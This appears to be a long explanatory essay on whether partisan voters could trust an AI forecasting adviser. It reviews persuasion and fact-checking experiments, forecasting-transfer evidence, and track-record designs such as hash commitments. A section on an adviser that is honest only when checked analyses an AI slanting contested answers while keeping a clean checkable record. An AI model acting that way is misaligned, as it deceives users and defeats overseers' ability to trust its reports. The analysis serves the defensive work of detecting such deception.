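Small party gaps in surveys might not last once politicians start attacking an AI as partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such attacks in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink manufacturing and cost jobs, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one such belief for three rounds with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

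The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions and measured their agreement with the mistaken belief before and after, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Condition | What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A waiting screen | 1.20 |
| General warning | AI can be biased, with no direction given | Almost the same as the control |
| Light partisan warning | ChatGPT's training data leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
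| Strong partisan warning | The same, plus evidence that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, favours the other party | 0.86 |

The strong warning therefore cut persuasion by

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%,

with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. The light warning cut it by 23% (9% to 35%), so the material about Altman may have added little. The general warning resembled the disclaimers that AI companies already show, and it had no detectable effect. People seem to care less that an AI might be biased than that it might be biased against them.

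The strong warning also made complete changes of mind rarer. In the control group, 34.4% of participants went from at least moderate agreement with the mistaken belief to no agreement at all, or to the economists' view. With the strong warning, 22.1% did.

To find out why, the researchers used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts, first on which participant was more argumentative and then on which was more dismissive. They combined these comparisons into a score for each person. People who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they dismissed the AI's points, which suggests the warning didn't make them disengage.

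DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning, in which people defend their party against an outsider. But someone who has just read that a source is slanted also has an honest reason to question it, and the two motives are hard to tell apart in the transcripts. Either way, a person who is still arguing might look at a track record, unlike someone who has stopped listening.

The warning worked about equally well on both parties. Its estimated effect was larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The effect extended beyond strong partisans and people who already distrusted AI. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. The partisan warnings raised that suspicion in both parties, and the gap between them was no longer statistically significant.

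The researchers used only true statements and real photographs. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's campaign. Opponents of a real AI adviser could use its owner's past in the same way to put off whichever side they wanted, even if developers had removed any slant from the model.

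### Fact-checkers that lean left or right

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave people chatbots with a real slant. Both bots used the same OpenAI model. The left-leaning one searched only left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the right-leaning one searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each was instructed to reflect its side's principles and to cite independent fact-checkers where possible, which helped keep it accurate.

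Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5 before and after questioning a bot about each one. In the first study, 412 people used one bot for four headlines and the other for the rest. In the second, each of 293 people chose one bot to use for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | Both bots in turn | Own choice of bot |
|---|---|---|
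| True headline, bot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

He and colleagues also report the size of these shifts as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rating from after the conversation is higher than one from before, minus the chance that it is lower. Its absolute value ranged from 0.37 to 0.54 for correct verdicts, which counts as medium to large, and from 0.14 to 0.42 for wrong ones.

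When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the bot correctly called it true. Participants had no immediate way to learn which verdicts were wrong, so they followed the bot whether it was right or wrong. The bots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the bot and the type of headline, so following them usually helped. But people's willingness to follow an AI that happens to be accurate is weak evidence that they can recognise accuracy.

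The bot's politics mattered little overall. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot had been built to share the participant's politics (Cliff's delta = 0.11). The bot's politics mattered more for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. Trust in these rose less when the bot also seemed politically distant than when it seemed closer to the middle (Cliff's delta = 0.27). This pattern did not appear for false headlines. It didn't appear in the second study either, but most people there had chosen a bot from their own side, which left few politically distant bots to test it with.

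That exception matters most for the two voters, because it covers unwelcome news from a source that seems to be on the other side. If an apparently liberal AI told a Republican that the tariff raised prices, the study suggests that the news would still have some effect, but less than if the AI had seemed moderate.

### One conversation is not reliance

The two experiments mostly agree. ChatGPT kept 72% of its persuasive effect even after the strong warning, and people moved towards the verdicts of slanted fact-checkers regardless of the direction of the slant. Differences in design probably explain where the results differ. The warnings told participants outright that the AI was biased against their side, whereas the fact-checking study listed the outlets each bot would use and left people to infer its politics. The fact-checkers also cited outside evidence on recent news, which may be easier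 to accept than an argument against a long-held belief about economics.

He and colleagues compare their result with an earlier experiment in which fact-checks from ChatGPT did not significantly help people tell true headlines from false ones. That version of ChatGPT could not search the web, identified only 15% of true headlines as true, and appeared in screenshots instead of live conversations. An AI's influence evidently depends a good deal on how well it performs the task and how people encounter it, so results for one system may not apply to another.

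More than half of Shin's survey respondents said they almost never trusted political information from chatbots, yet in these experiments one short conversation could reverse the views of a third of people on an economic question. People who join online studies may be more open to AI than the general public. It is also possible to distrust a source in general and still find some of its arguments convincing.

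Being persuaded by an argument is different from relying on a source. ChatGPT had no track record to show in these conversations, and participants were responding to its reasons. Goldman thought reasons were a poor guide to expertise for people who couldn't judge them. The proposed forecasting adviser would work only if people accepted its answers because of its record, even when they couldn't follow its reasons.

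Both experiments also paid people to talk to an AI and measured their views immediately afterwards. Outside an experiment, voters who are suspicious of an AI can choose not to consult it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the strong warning made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A small drop after one conversation could grow over time if it keeps people from coming back.

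### Which AI do partisans choose?

When people could choose their fact-checker, most partisans picked the one that matched their politics. In the second study by He and colleagues, 89% of liberals and three quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning bot, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning bot was slightly less accurate in both studies, but participants saw only a list of news outlets before they chose. Nobody has tested whether they would have chosen differently if they had also seen the bots' accuracy.

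The same sorting happens on the social network X, where users can tag an AI in a reply and ask whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected about 1.7 million such requests from February to September 2025. Users who asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity, an AI search company's bot, were more likely to be Democrats.

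Accuracy doesn't seem to explain this. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, but the sample is far too small to establish a difference of that size. (The human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time.) Grok also doesn't reliably take the Republican side. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Andrew Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study of the main models available by late summer 2025, in which Americans judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions to be the most left-wing. Republicans may be choosing Grok because of its owner or reputation rather than its answers.

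Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently. Naming Perplexity caused no such split. This is the closest thing to a replication of the ChatGPT warning experiment, with a brand name in place of the warning, and it supports the same conclusion. It also suggests that the problem lies with particular companies rather than with AI in general.

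If Democrats and Republicans come to rely on different AIs, they may end up with different facts. On 13.6% of the posts that both bots rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false. For now, chatbot use overall is less divided by party than use on X suggests. Gottfried and colleagues found that half of Democrats and 49% of Republicans use chatbots. ChatGPT is by far the most popular, used by 44% of adults, while about one in ten or fewer use Grok.

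### Is a machine at an advantage?

Few studies compare an AI directly with a human source, and in those that do, the AI has slightly more influence on people who distrust the usual experts. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, found that AI fact-checks can do more than traditional ones to stop Republicans sharing false posts from other Republicans. An earlier study by Horne, cited by He and colleagues, found that among people with little trust in news organisations, AI warning labels reduced trust in headlines more than labels from other sources did. One explanation is that people assume machines are objective. If so, that assumption would be easy to weaken, since a few sentences about training data reduced ChatGPT's influence.

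The partisan discount looks similar for humans and AI. The 28% reduction for ChatGPT falls between two results from Zhang and Rand, a 69% reduction at low stakes among Democrats with a Republican adviser and an insignificant gap among Republicans, although the experiments differ too much for a precise comparison. In the shape-sorting experiment, too, participants consulted the accurate opponent too rarely but often changed their answers when they did. For both human and AI sources, politics seems to affect whom partisans ask at least as much as how they respond to the answer.

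### Seeing whether the machine was right

Participants in the experiments on political questions could not check the AI's answers. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied people who learned the right answer every time. Laypeople answered 30 science questions, and medical doctors made 30 diagnoses. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could change their own. They then learned who had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

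Trust after one problem strongly predicted behaviour on the next. When the AI disagreed with them, people with higher trust were more likely to switch to its answer, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 across levels of trust. (These correlations describe averages for each trust level, and individuals would be less predictable.)

High trust made people follow the AI when they shouldn't have. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Low trust had the opposite cost, because they then rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The AI's accuracy didn't depend on how much people trusted it, so many of these swings in reliance simply made decisions worse. Thirty answers is also a short record. For an AI that is right 71% of the time, as this one was, the standard error after 30 problems is

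√(0.71 × 0.29 / 30) ≈ 8 percentage points.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested an overconfident AI on the science questions. It was right 64% of the time, and answers it gave with 95% confidence were right only about 80% of the time. Moments of low trust were most common with this version. People may have noticed that it was less accurate, or its confident mistakes may have put them off. If confident mistakes are the main cause, good calibration would protect an adviser's reputation as well as improve its Brier score.

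A well-calibrated AI will still often look wrong, and someone who counts every 70% forecast that doesn't come true as an error may lose trust in it. A partisan would have an extra reason to remember the misses that hurt their side. These participants had no such reason, because the science questions and diagnoses weren't political. Each condition also had only 20 or 30 people.

Explanations can partly correct misplaced trust. When the AI explained its answer only to people whose trust was low, they rejected 13% to 31% fewer of its correct answers. When it gave people with high trust a reason it might be wrong, they accepted 10% to 23% fewer of its wrong answers. Always showing everyone the explanations worked less well, and in the medical task, doctors made less accurate decisions when they always saw explanations supporting the AI's answer.

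People who distrust an AI may prefer to look at its evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict, and most named these as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who trusted the AI less relied more on the documents, while those who trusted it more relied more on its explanations.

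This is encouraging for a public track record, which also lets doubters check the AI for themselves. But the documents were on the same screen as the verdict. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, the evidence was behind links to outside pages, and participants opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. A voter who asks about a tariff is probably even less likely to look up a table of old forecasts.

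## Does accuracy on checkable questions justify belief on contested ones?

An AI's good record justifies more belief in some contested claims than in others. If it has forecast employment well for years, people have good reason to believe its next employment forecast. They have less reason to believe its explanation of why jobs disappeared, and none to adopt its view of what a fair wage is. Even a perfect record can't rule out that the AI is honest only when people can check its answers.

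### Four kinds of contested claim

Suppose a US state is considering whether to raise its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. Supporters and opponents may disagree about four kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | When people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term forecast | Restaurants in the state will employ fewer people next December than they do now | Next December |
| Conditional claim about a policy | If the state raises the minimum wage, restaurants will employ fewer people two years later | Two years after a rise, if there is one |
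| Claim about causes or the distant future | The last rise cost jobs; high minimum wages will lead to more automation by 2056 | Never directly, or in 2056 |
| Value judgement | Higher pay for many workers is worth some lost jobs | Never |

The AI's record applies most directly to the near-term forecast, because it resembles questions the AI has already answered. But the forecast may not settle much of the dispute, since both sides could expect fewer restaurant jobs and disagree about the cause.

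People may struggle to check a forecast for 2056 even when 2056 arrives. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, points out that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can become uncheckable if nobody reliably measures the relevant figure any more.

A predictive track record can't settle the value judgement, because people can accept the same forecasts and still disagree about the policy. Suppose both sides accept that the rise would give 100,000 workers an extra $2,000 a year and eliminate 2,000 jobs that paid $25,000 a year. The gains come to $200 million a year and the losses to $50 million. One voter supports the rise because the gains are four times as large. Another opposes it because they think losing a job hurts someone far more than an extra $2,000 helps. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that an AI asked how to vote should describe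 what the country might look like under each candidate and discuss with the voter which is better, rather than name a candidate.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

An AI might give a 60% chance that restaurant employment falls if the state raises the minimum wage, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The state will do only one of these things, so nobody can score the other forecast. If the 40% should also have been 60%, raising the wage doesn't change the chance of job losses, even if the 60% forecast was accurate.

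States set their own minimum wages, so a patient evaluator could collect enough cases to score both forecasts. But correct conditional forecasts could still mislead voters, as in the tariff-repeal example, if states tend to raise wages when their economies are booming. Statisticians therefore distinguish between

P(jobs fall | rise) and P(jobs fall | do(rise)).

The expression on the left is the chance of job losses in places where a rise happens. The one on the right is the chance of job losses if somebody imposes a rise regardless of the circumstances, which is what a voter needs to know. The two would be equal if states chose their wage policies by lottery. Since they don't, conditional forecasts have much the same problems as observational studies. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger dynomight, makes the same point about conditional betting markets.

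In Alexander's example, the Democratic Party asks an AI whether to nominate Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for president. The AI might reason that a socialist would probably win the nomination only during an economic crisis, and that voters would blame the Republicans for the crisis. It might therefore give the Democrats a 90% chance of winning the election with Ocasio-Cortez and 50% with Newsom. But Newsom could still be the stronger candidate in both a crisis and a boom, in which case the party would hurt its chances by nominating Ocasio-Cortez because of this forecast.

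Real AIs reason like this. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion of damage if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced models, and if it didn't. The answers were 62% with a pause and 8% without one. Its stated reason was that such a law was very unlikely (it gave 1.5%) and would probably follow some shock that also made the damage more likely.

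FutureSearch now sells causal forecasts for close, hard-to-reverse decisions made by a specific person who supplies the background. The company tells its system to answer as if advising the decision-maker in person and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. This suits a foundation deciding on a grant, but is less suited to setting a minimum wage, because a whole legislature decides and can change the law the next year.

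The company advertises that its underlying forecaster has a validated record, but that record is for ordinary forecasts. The company bases its confidence in its causal forecasts on practical experience and the reasoning it has seen the system produce. Its customers are therefore already transferring trust from checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to score causal forecasts in its Freeciv games. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) report two small trials in which they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. They call them demonstrations, so the results don't yet show how good AIs are at predicting the effects of a decision.

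### Does forecasting skill carry over?

The argument for trusting a good forecaster on contested questions is that they use much the same method on every subject. Someone who looks up how often similar things have happened and resists wishful thinking should also do better than most people on questions about the minimum wage. An AI forecaster may be especially consistent because the same program handles every question.

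Some evidence suggests that forecasting accuracy carries over from one domain to another. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' scores at forecasting the strategy game Freeciv with their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which concern real-world statistics. The rank correlation was 0.43, so models that did better on one tended to do better on the other. The game scores had a slightly stronger correlation, 0.48, with an index of general AI capability, so good forecasters may do well on both simply because they are more capable models. Correlations of this size also leave room for many exceptions.

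Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found an important exception in which more capable models make worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. It occurs when a quantity grows faster and faster but might suddenly collapse, as in some epidemics and financial bubbles. Lee and colleagues give an example from the game, where a model stated a level that a civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, the treasury fell below that level about half the time. Someone who used the models' general record to decide which to trust for these forecasts would have chosen the wrong ones.

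Forecasts also have to stay accurate over longer periods. In Freeciv, the average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Newer models have outperformed these nine, but they may also become less accurate as they forecast further ahead.

The best evidence on human forecasters comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also predicted which borders would change. By 2022 the researchers could score all the answers.

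| Topic | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons, and specialists on borders had no advantage even in the short run. This suggests that an advantage on short-run questions is some reason to expect one on long-run questions about the same topic. But the samples included only 15 specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. The result also depends on how history happened to turn out. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the nuclear specialists would have lost their advantage if there had been a nuclear war before 2022.

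Accuracy on checkable questions seems to be a weaker guide to distant questions of a different kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyzes the 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters disagreed about human extinction. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Participants who had been more accurate on these did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. The two groups had also been about equally accurate. The record would therefore have given a newcomer almost no help in choosing between a 6% and a 1% chance of extinction.

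The finding shows that two sides can have equally good records and still disagree about the contested question. It doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because nobody knows which extinction estimate is right. The 38 questions may also have been a poor test of skill, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

Evaluators could make a better case for transfer by measuring how quickly an AI's advantage shrinks as it forecasts further ahead. Suppose it beats a simple baseline by 0.06 Brier points on questions one month ahead, 0.05 at one year and 0.045 at three years. It would be reasonable to expect some advantage at ten years, but not if the figures were 0.06, 0.02 and 0. Evaluators could make the same comparison as questions become more political, from crop yields to restaurant jobs after a wage rise. If the AI kept an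 advantage in both tests, that would be a good reason to give its contested answers some weight.

### An adviser that is honest only when people can check

Even an adviser whose skill carries over perfectly might not use it honestly. Suppose one AI is honest about everything, while another is honest on checkable questions and slants its answers on the rest. If they are equally skilled, they will produce the same record. By Bayes' rule,

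odds after the record = odds before × P(record | honest everywhere) / P(record | honest only when checked).

The two probabilities on the right are equal, so their ratio is 1. Someone who starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the AI is honest everywhere should still have odds of 9 to 1 after ten or ten thousand checked forecasts.

A record can still show that the AI isn't incompetent. Suppose two voters each think there is a 50% chance that it is, but have opposite suspicions about its honesty. A long, excellent record then changes their beliefs as follows:

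| Voter | Honest everywhere | Honest only when checked | Incompetent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, before the record | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Trusting, after it | 90% | 10% | About 0% |
| Suspicious, before the record | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Suspicious, after it | 10% | 90% | About 0% |

Both voters reasoned correctly from the same facts. The AI's record doubled the trusting voter's confidence that it is honest everywhere and the suspicious voter's confidence that it is a skilled deceiver.

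Now the AI says that the minimum-wage rise won't cost jobs, which is the answer the suspicious voter expected from a slanted adviser. Assume that both voters were undecided about the effect on jobs, that an honest AI would be right 80% of the time on such a question, and that a slanted one would give this answer regardless. The trusting voter should now be

(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 75%

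sure that the rise won't cost jobs. The same calculation gives the suspicious voter only 52%.

This problem is more serious for AI than for most human experts. A forecasting question usually includes a date and an outcome source, so a model could easily learn to recognise questions that people will check. It could also become selectively honest without anyone intending it, because developers can train it on outcomes only where outcomes exist. The researcher Lukas Finnveden expects that developers will have to rely on human feedback for forecasts more than about a year ahead. If the people giving that feedback favour one side, the model may learn to favour it too on contested questions, while its short-term record stays excellent.

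One reply to the argument is that the odds stay at 9 to 1 only if the track record is the only evidence. An answer that hurts the side the AI supposedly favours would be further evidence. If the AI in the example had said that the rise would cost jobs, both voters should have become 80% sure that it would, because the slanted adviser would never have said so. A cleverer deceiver might sometimes give such answers to win trust, but it would lose some influence by doing so.

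A slanted adviser also has to keep its contested claims consistent with its forecasts. If it denies that minimum-wage rises reduce employment but, to protect its record, forecasts fewer restaurant jobs every time a state adopts one, people could reasonably ask it to explain the discrepancy. Deception is easier when the contested claim has few checkable consequences, and riskier if evaluators later check a random sample of answers that the AI expected nobody to check.

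Finally, voters have to compare the AI with the other sources they might believe. A party's favourite economist can also be careful about checkable facts and slanted about everything else, and may have no public record at all. A track record can't prove honesty, but that alone is no reason to prefer a source whose competence is also unknown.

### Using medium-term forecasts as a testing ground

Finnveden proposes that researchers use medium-term forecasts to find out which kinds of argument, and which ways of working with an AI, tend to produce accurate answers. They could then apply these lessons to questions whose outcomes won't be known for decades.

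People would have to be able to understand the lessons. Someone could sensibly apply a lesson like "arguments from analogy usually work badly" to the year 2056. If the only lesson is that a 100,000-word prompt gives good results for unknown reasons, nobody can tell whether the prompt will keep working.

Finnveden also proposes having a team make an AI's medium-term forecasts as subtly misleading as possible, then checking whether people who take its advice notice. If they don't, we should assume that a deceptive AI could fool us about the long term too. This test addresses selective honesty more directly than a longer record would, because it checks whether people can detect a slanted adviser before they depend on one. The test can't show that a particular AI is honest, and an AI might still behave differently on a rare, high-stakes question.

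Choosing better questions would help too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional trees* describes interviewing experts to find near-term events that should change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the resulting questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, though only eight superforecasters made the estimates behind this comparison. The same method could find events that supporters and opponents of a minimum wage both consider relevant, so less of their dispute would depend on trust.

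### Do opponents share any neutral ground?

There may be no neutral way to tell who is good at some subjects. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if novices have no way to test who is an expert in it and it has no links to another subject where they do. Particle physics isn't an island. Most people can't judge a particle physicist, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and nuclear engineers rely on particle physics. Morality is one of Nguyen's most likely examples of an island, and macroeconomics may at least lack a test that novices can use.

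Accurate forecasts could support an AI's contested claims about economics, but only if the forecasts depend on the knowledge in dispute. A working reactor is evidence for the physics behind it because the reactor would fail if that physics were badly wrong. But an AI could forecast inflation very well and still be badly wrong about the minimum wage. A useful test is whether the forecasts would probably have been worse if the AI had been wrong about the contested claim. Forecasts of restaurant jobs after twenty minimum-wage increases pass this test fairly well, and forecasts of football matches fail it. Some people trust weather forecasts but doubt climate science, which suggests that even closely related forecasts may not persuade people.

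On an island, people have to use their own judgement to choose experts, so someone with poor judgement will choose poor experts, who then reinforce the original mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and argues that it can happen without laziness or dishonesty. Similarly, in Gentzkow and colleagues' model, one small error can lead people to trust opposing sources. Opponents on an island also lack a shared way to certify experts. Nguyen writes that libertarians and progressives might agree on who counts as an economist and still disagree about which economists deserve the most trust.

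Nguyen argues that expert advice can still be useful on an island. You can recognise that an adviser knows more than you if they keep raising arguments that you hadn't thought of and that, on reflection, seem better than your own. An AI could help people think about fairness in this way without any forecasting record. But this works only for people whose judgement is already fairly good, so it can't help those who are badly mistaken.

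The philosopher Adam Elga argues that when an adviser disagrees with you, how much you should change your mind depends on how likely you thought the adviser was to be right in such a disagreement, leaving aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. If you and an equally good judge watch a horse race and disagree about who won, you should think each of you is equally likely to be right. You can't conclude that the other person is the worse judge merely because you disagree. Likewise, a voter can't dismiss a well-tested AI merely because it gave an answer on the minimum wage that the voter thinks is wrong.

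Elga thinks political disputes are often harder than this. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about much that bears on it, including souls and rights. If Ann sets all these opinions aside, she has too little left to judge Beth by. She may know that Beth is excellent at mathematics, but her wider outlook affects whether she thinks that makes someone good at ethics. Opponents may likewise have no neutral way to decide whether an AI's record is relevant to their dispute, which strengthens Levy's objection that they can accept the record and still deny its relevance.

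The objection is weaker when disagreement is narrower. Elga accepts that people who disagree about only a few linked issues should often give each other's views significant weight. The two sides of a minimum-wage dispute can judge an AI's employment forecasts without agreeing about the minimum wage. They might agree that someone who has repeatedly and correctly predicted what happens to jobs after a wage rise probably knows something about the next one. They are much less likely to agree that this skill qualifies anyone to say what workers deserve.

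Some people may reject even this common ground. According to Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, people in an echo chamber have learned to distrust all outside sources, and showing them contrary evidence can strengthen that distrust. The suspicious voter in the table reacted similarly, becoming more convinced that the AI was a skilled deceiver as its record improved.

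## How could an AI adviser be built so that both sides can check it?

An AI adviser would be easier for both sides to check if someone other than its developer chose the questions, decided whether its predictions came true and kept the records. No adviser seems to work this way yet, but people have tried most of these measures elsewhere, and developers can learn from where those attempts failed.

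### Questions that both sides write

A developer who chooses the questions used to test an AI's forecasts can leave out the ones partisans care about. Supporters and opponents of a policy could nominate the questions instead. Each side would submit questions it expects an AI leaning the other way to get wrong, and a public lottery would choose among them. Each side could ask for clearer wording in the other's questions but could not veto them. With a veto, each side would remove the questions it feared, and the AI would be left forecasting things nobody disputes.

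It would also help if both sides gave their own probabilities when they nominated questions, so the lottery could favour those on which they disagree. Such questions can be hard to find, as the project on AI risk showed. The activists who volunteer to nominate them may also care about different things from ordinary voters.

Prediction markets show how much the wording matters. Traders bet on whether the singer Cardi B would perform during the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, and she danced on stage. Polymarket ruled that dancing was a performance, while Kalshi declined to decide, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). Kalshi cited the ambiguity and settled at the last price before it paused trading, which was 26 cents for yes, according to Fortune (2026).

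Dates can also cause disputes over how a question should be settled. A Polymarket contract asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. The Defiant (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last days of May but didn't disclose the sale until June 1. The contract settled as "no", with 98.6% of the voting power in favour, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Questions about jobs need similar care because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises its monthly figures after first publishing them.

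### Outcome sources that both sides accept

The two parties don't equally trust official statistics, which are the obvious way to settle economic questions. For *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), YouGov asked 1,063 US adult citizens in February how trustworthy various agencies were. The table shows the percentage who called each one trustworthy minus the percentage who called it untrustworthy.

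| Agency | What it could settle | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Temperatures and storms | +40 | +33 |
| Census Bureau | Population | +27 | +21 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Prices and jobs | +4 | +20 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Pollution | +21 | +1 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Disease | +24 | −3 |

Only about 350 Democrats and 285 Republicans answered, so the smaller gaps mean little. About half of each party also gave the BLS a neutral rating or had no opinion.

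People have stronger views about the figures themselves. A second YouGov survey found that 67% of Republicans but only 22% of Democrats trusted the federal government's economic data. The share among Democrats had been 54% in March 2025. Some of their doubts may be reasonable, since *Six in 10 Americans don’t trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) reports that the government has lost many of its statisticians and that experts have warned about the quality of its data. The partisan swing that AP-NORC measured between 2024 and 2026 also suggests that an agency both sides accept today may later lose the support of one side.

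Even elections lack a source that everyone trusts. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders report that 44% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans had high trust in official certifications of election results. But another third of all adults had moderate trust, so most people might still accept a certified result.

One remedy is to name a second source in advance, such as a private price index, and publish the score under both. Canceling every question on which the sources disagree would be worse, because it would remove the most political questions from the record. It also matters whether people think the official figure is too high or too low. In YouGov's survey, 59% of Democrats thought the government underestimated inflation. They should readily accept an official report that inflation exceeded 3%, and object only if the report put it at 3% or less.

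Someone also has to settle disputes, and that person should have no stake in the answer. Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token. A Wall Street Journal analysis, cited in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, found that at least one voter had money staked on the outcome in about a fifth of disputes. For an AI adviser, each side could appoint one judge, and those two could choose a third before the forecasts begin.

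### Forecasts that nobody can alter or drop

A cryptographic commitment stops a developer from changing a forecast later. The developer runs the forecast through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string as a fingerprint. Changing 38% to 39% would produce a completely different fingerprint. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the usual formula,

c = Hash(m ‖ r),

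where m is the forecast, r is a long random number, and ‖ joins the two together. The random number keeps the forecast secret until the developer reveals both. Without it, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) built a system of this kind. Each AI submits a fingerprint of its forecasts to a public blockchain before a deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards, so no AI can copy another's answers. A program then calculates each AI's Brier score and how much better or worse its forecasts were than the market price. The paper's results come from a simulation, so they don't yet show how well real AIs forecast.

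A fingerprint proves that a forecast is old only if someone else recorded the date. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) lists 37 predictions whose fingerprints the researchers kept in their own private repository. As the paper acknowledges, no third party timestamped them, so readers have to take the dates on trust. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports two independent timestamps for each sealed file. One is a timestamping authority's receipt, which anyone can check offline. The other places the fingerprint in the Bitcoin blockchain, which the researchers don't control.

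Timestamps don't stop a developer from leaving forecasts out. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. A developer who sealed all of them could later reveal only the correct set. The organisers should therefore number the questions and accept only one fingerprint for each.

They also need a harsh rule for forecasts that a developer never reveals. If they counted these as 50%, as ForecastBench does with missing answers, each would get a Brier score of 0.25, and a developer who knew the outcomes would hide every forecast that would have scored worse. Giving hidden forecasts the worst possible score, 1, removes that incentive. Foresight Arena has another loophole. Anyone can register, so a company could enter a hundred AIs under different names and advertise the luckiest. Developers should have to declare all their entries.

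Few voters will check a fingerprint themselves, but each party could have its own technicians do it. A Republican could then take a fellow Republican's word that the record was complete.

### What a new model inherits

Developers can change a model without telling anyone, so its track record may describe an earlier version. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" every hour to 189 online services that run language models. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words, since a lasting shift suggests that something has changed. In a little over four months, they found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. When they asked some providers about earlier cases, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply.

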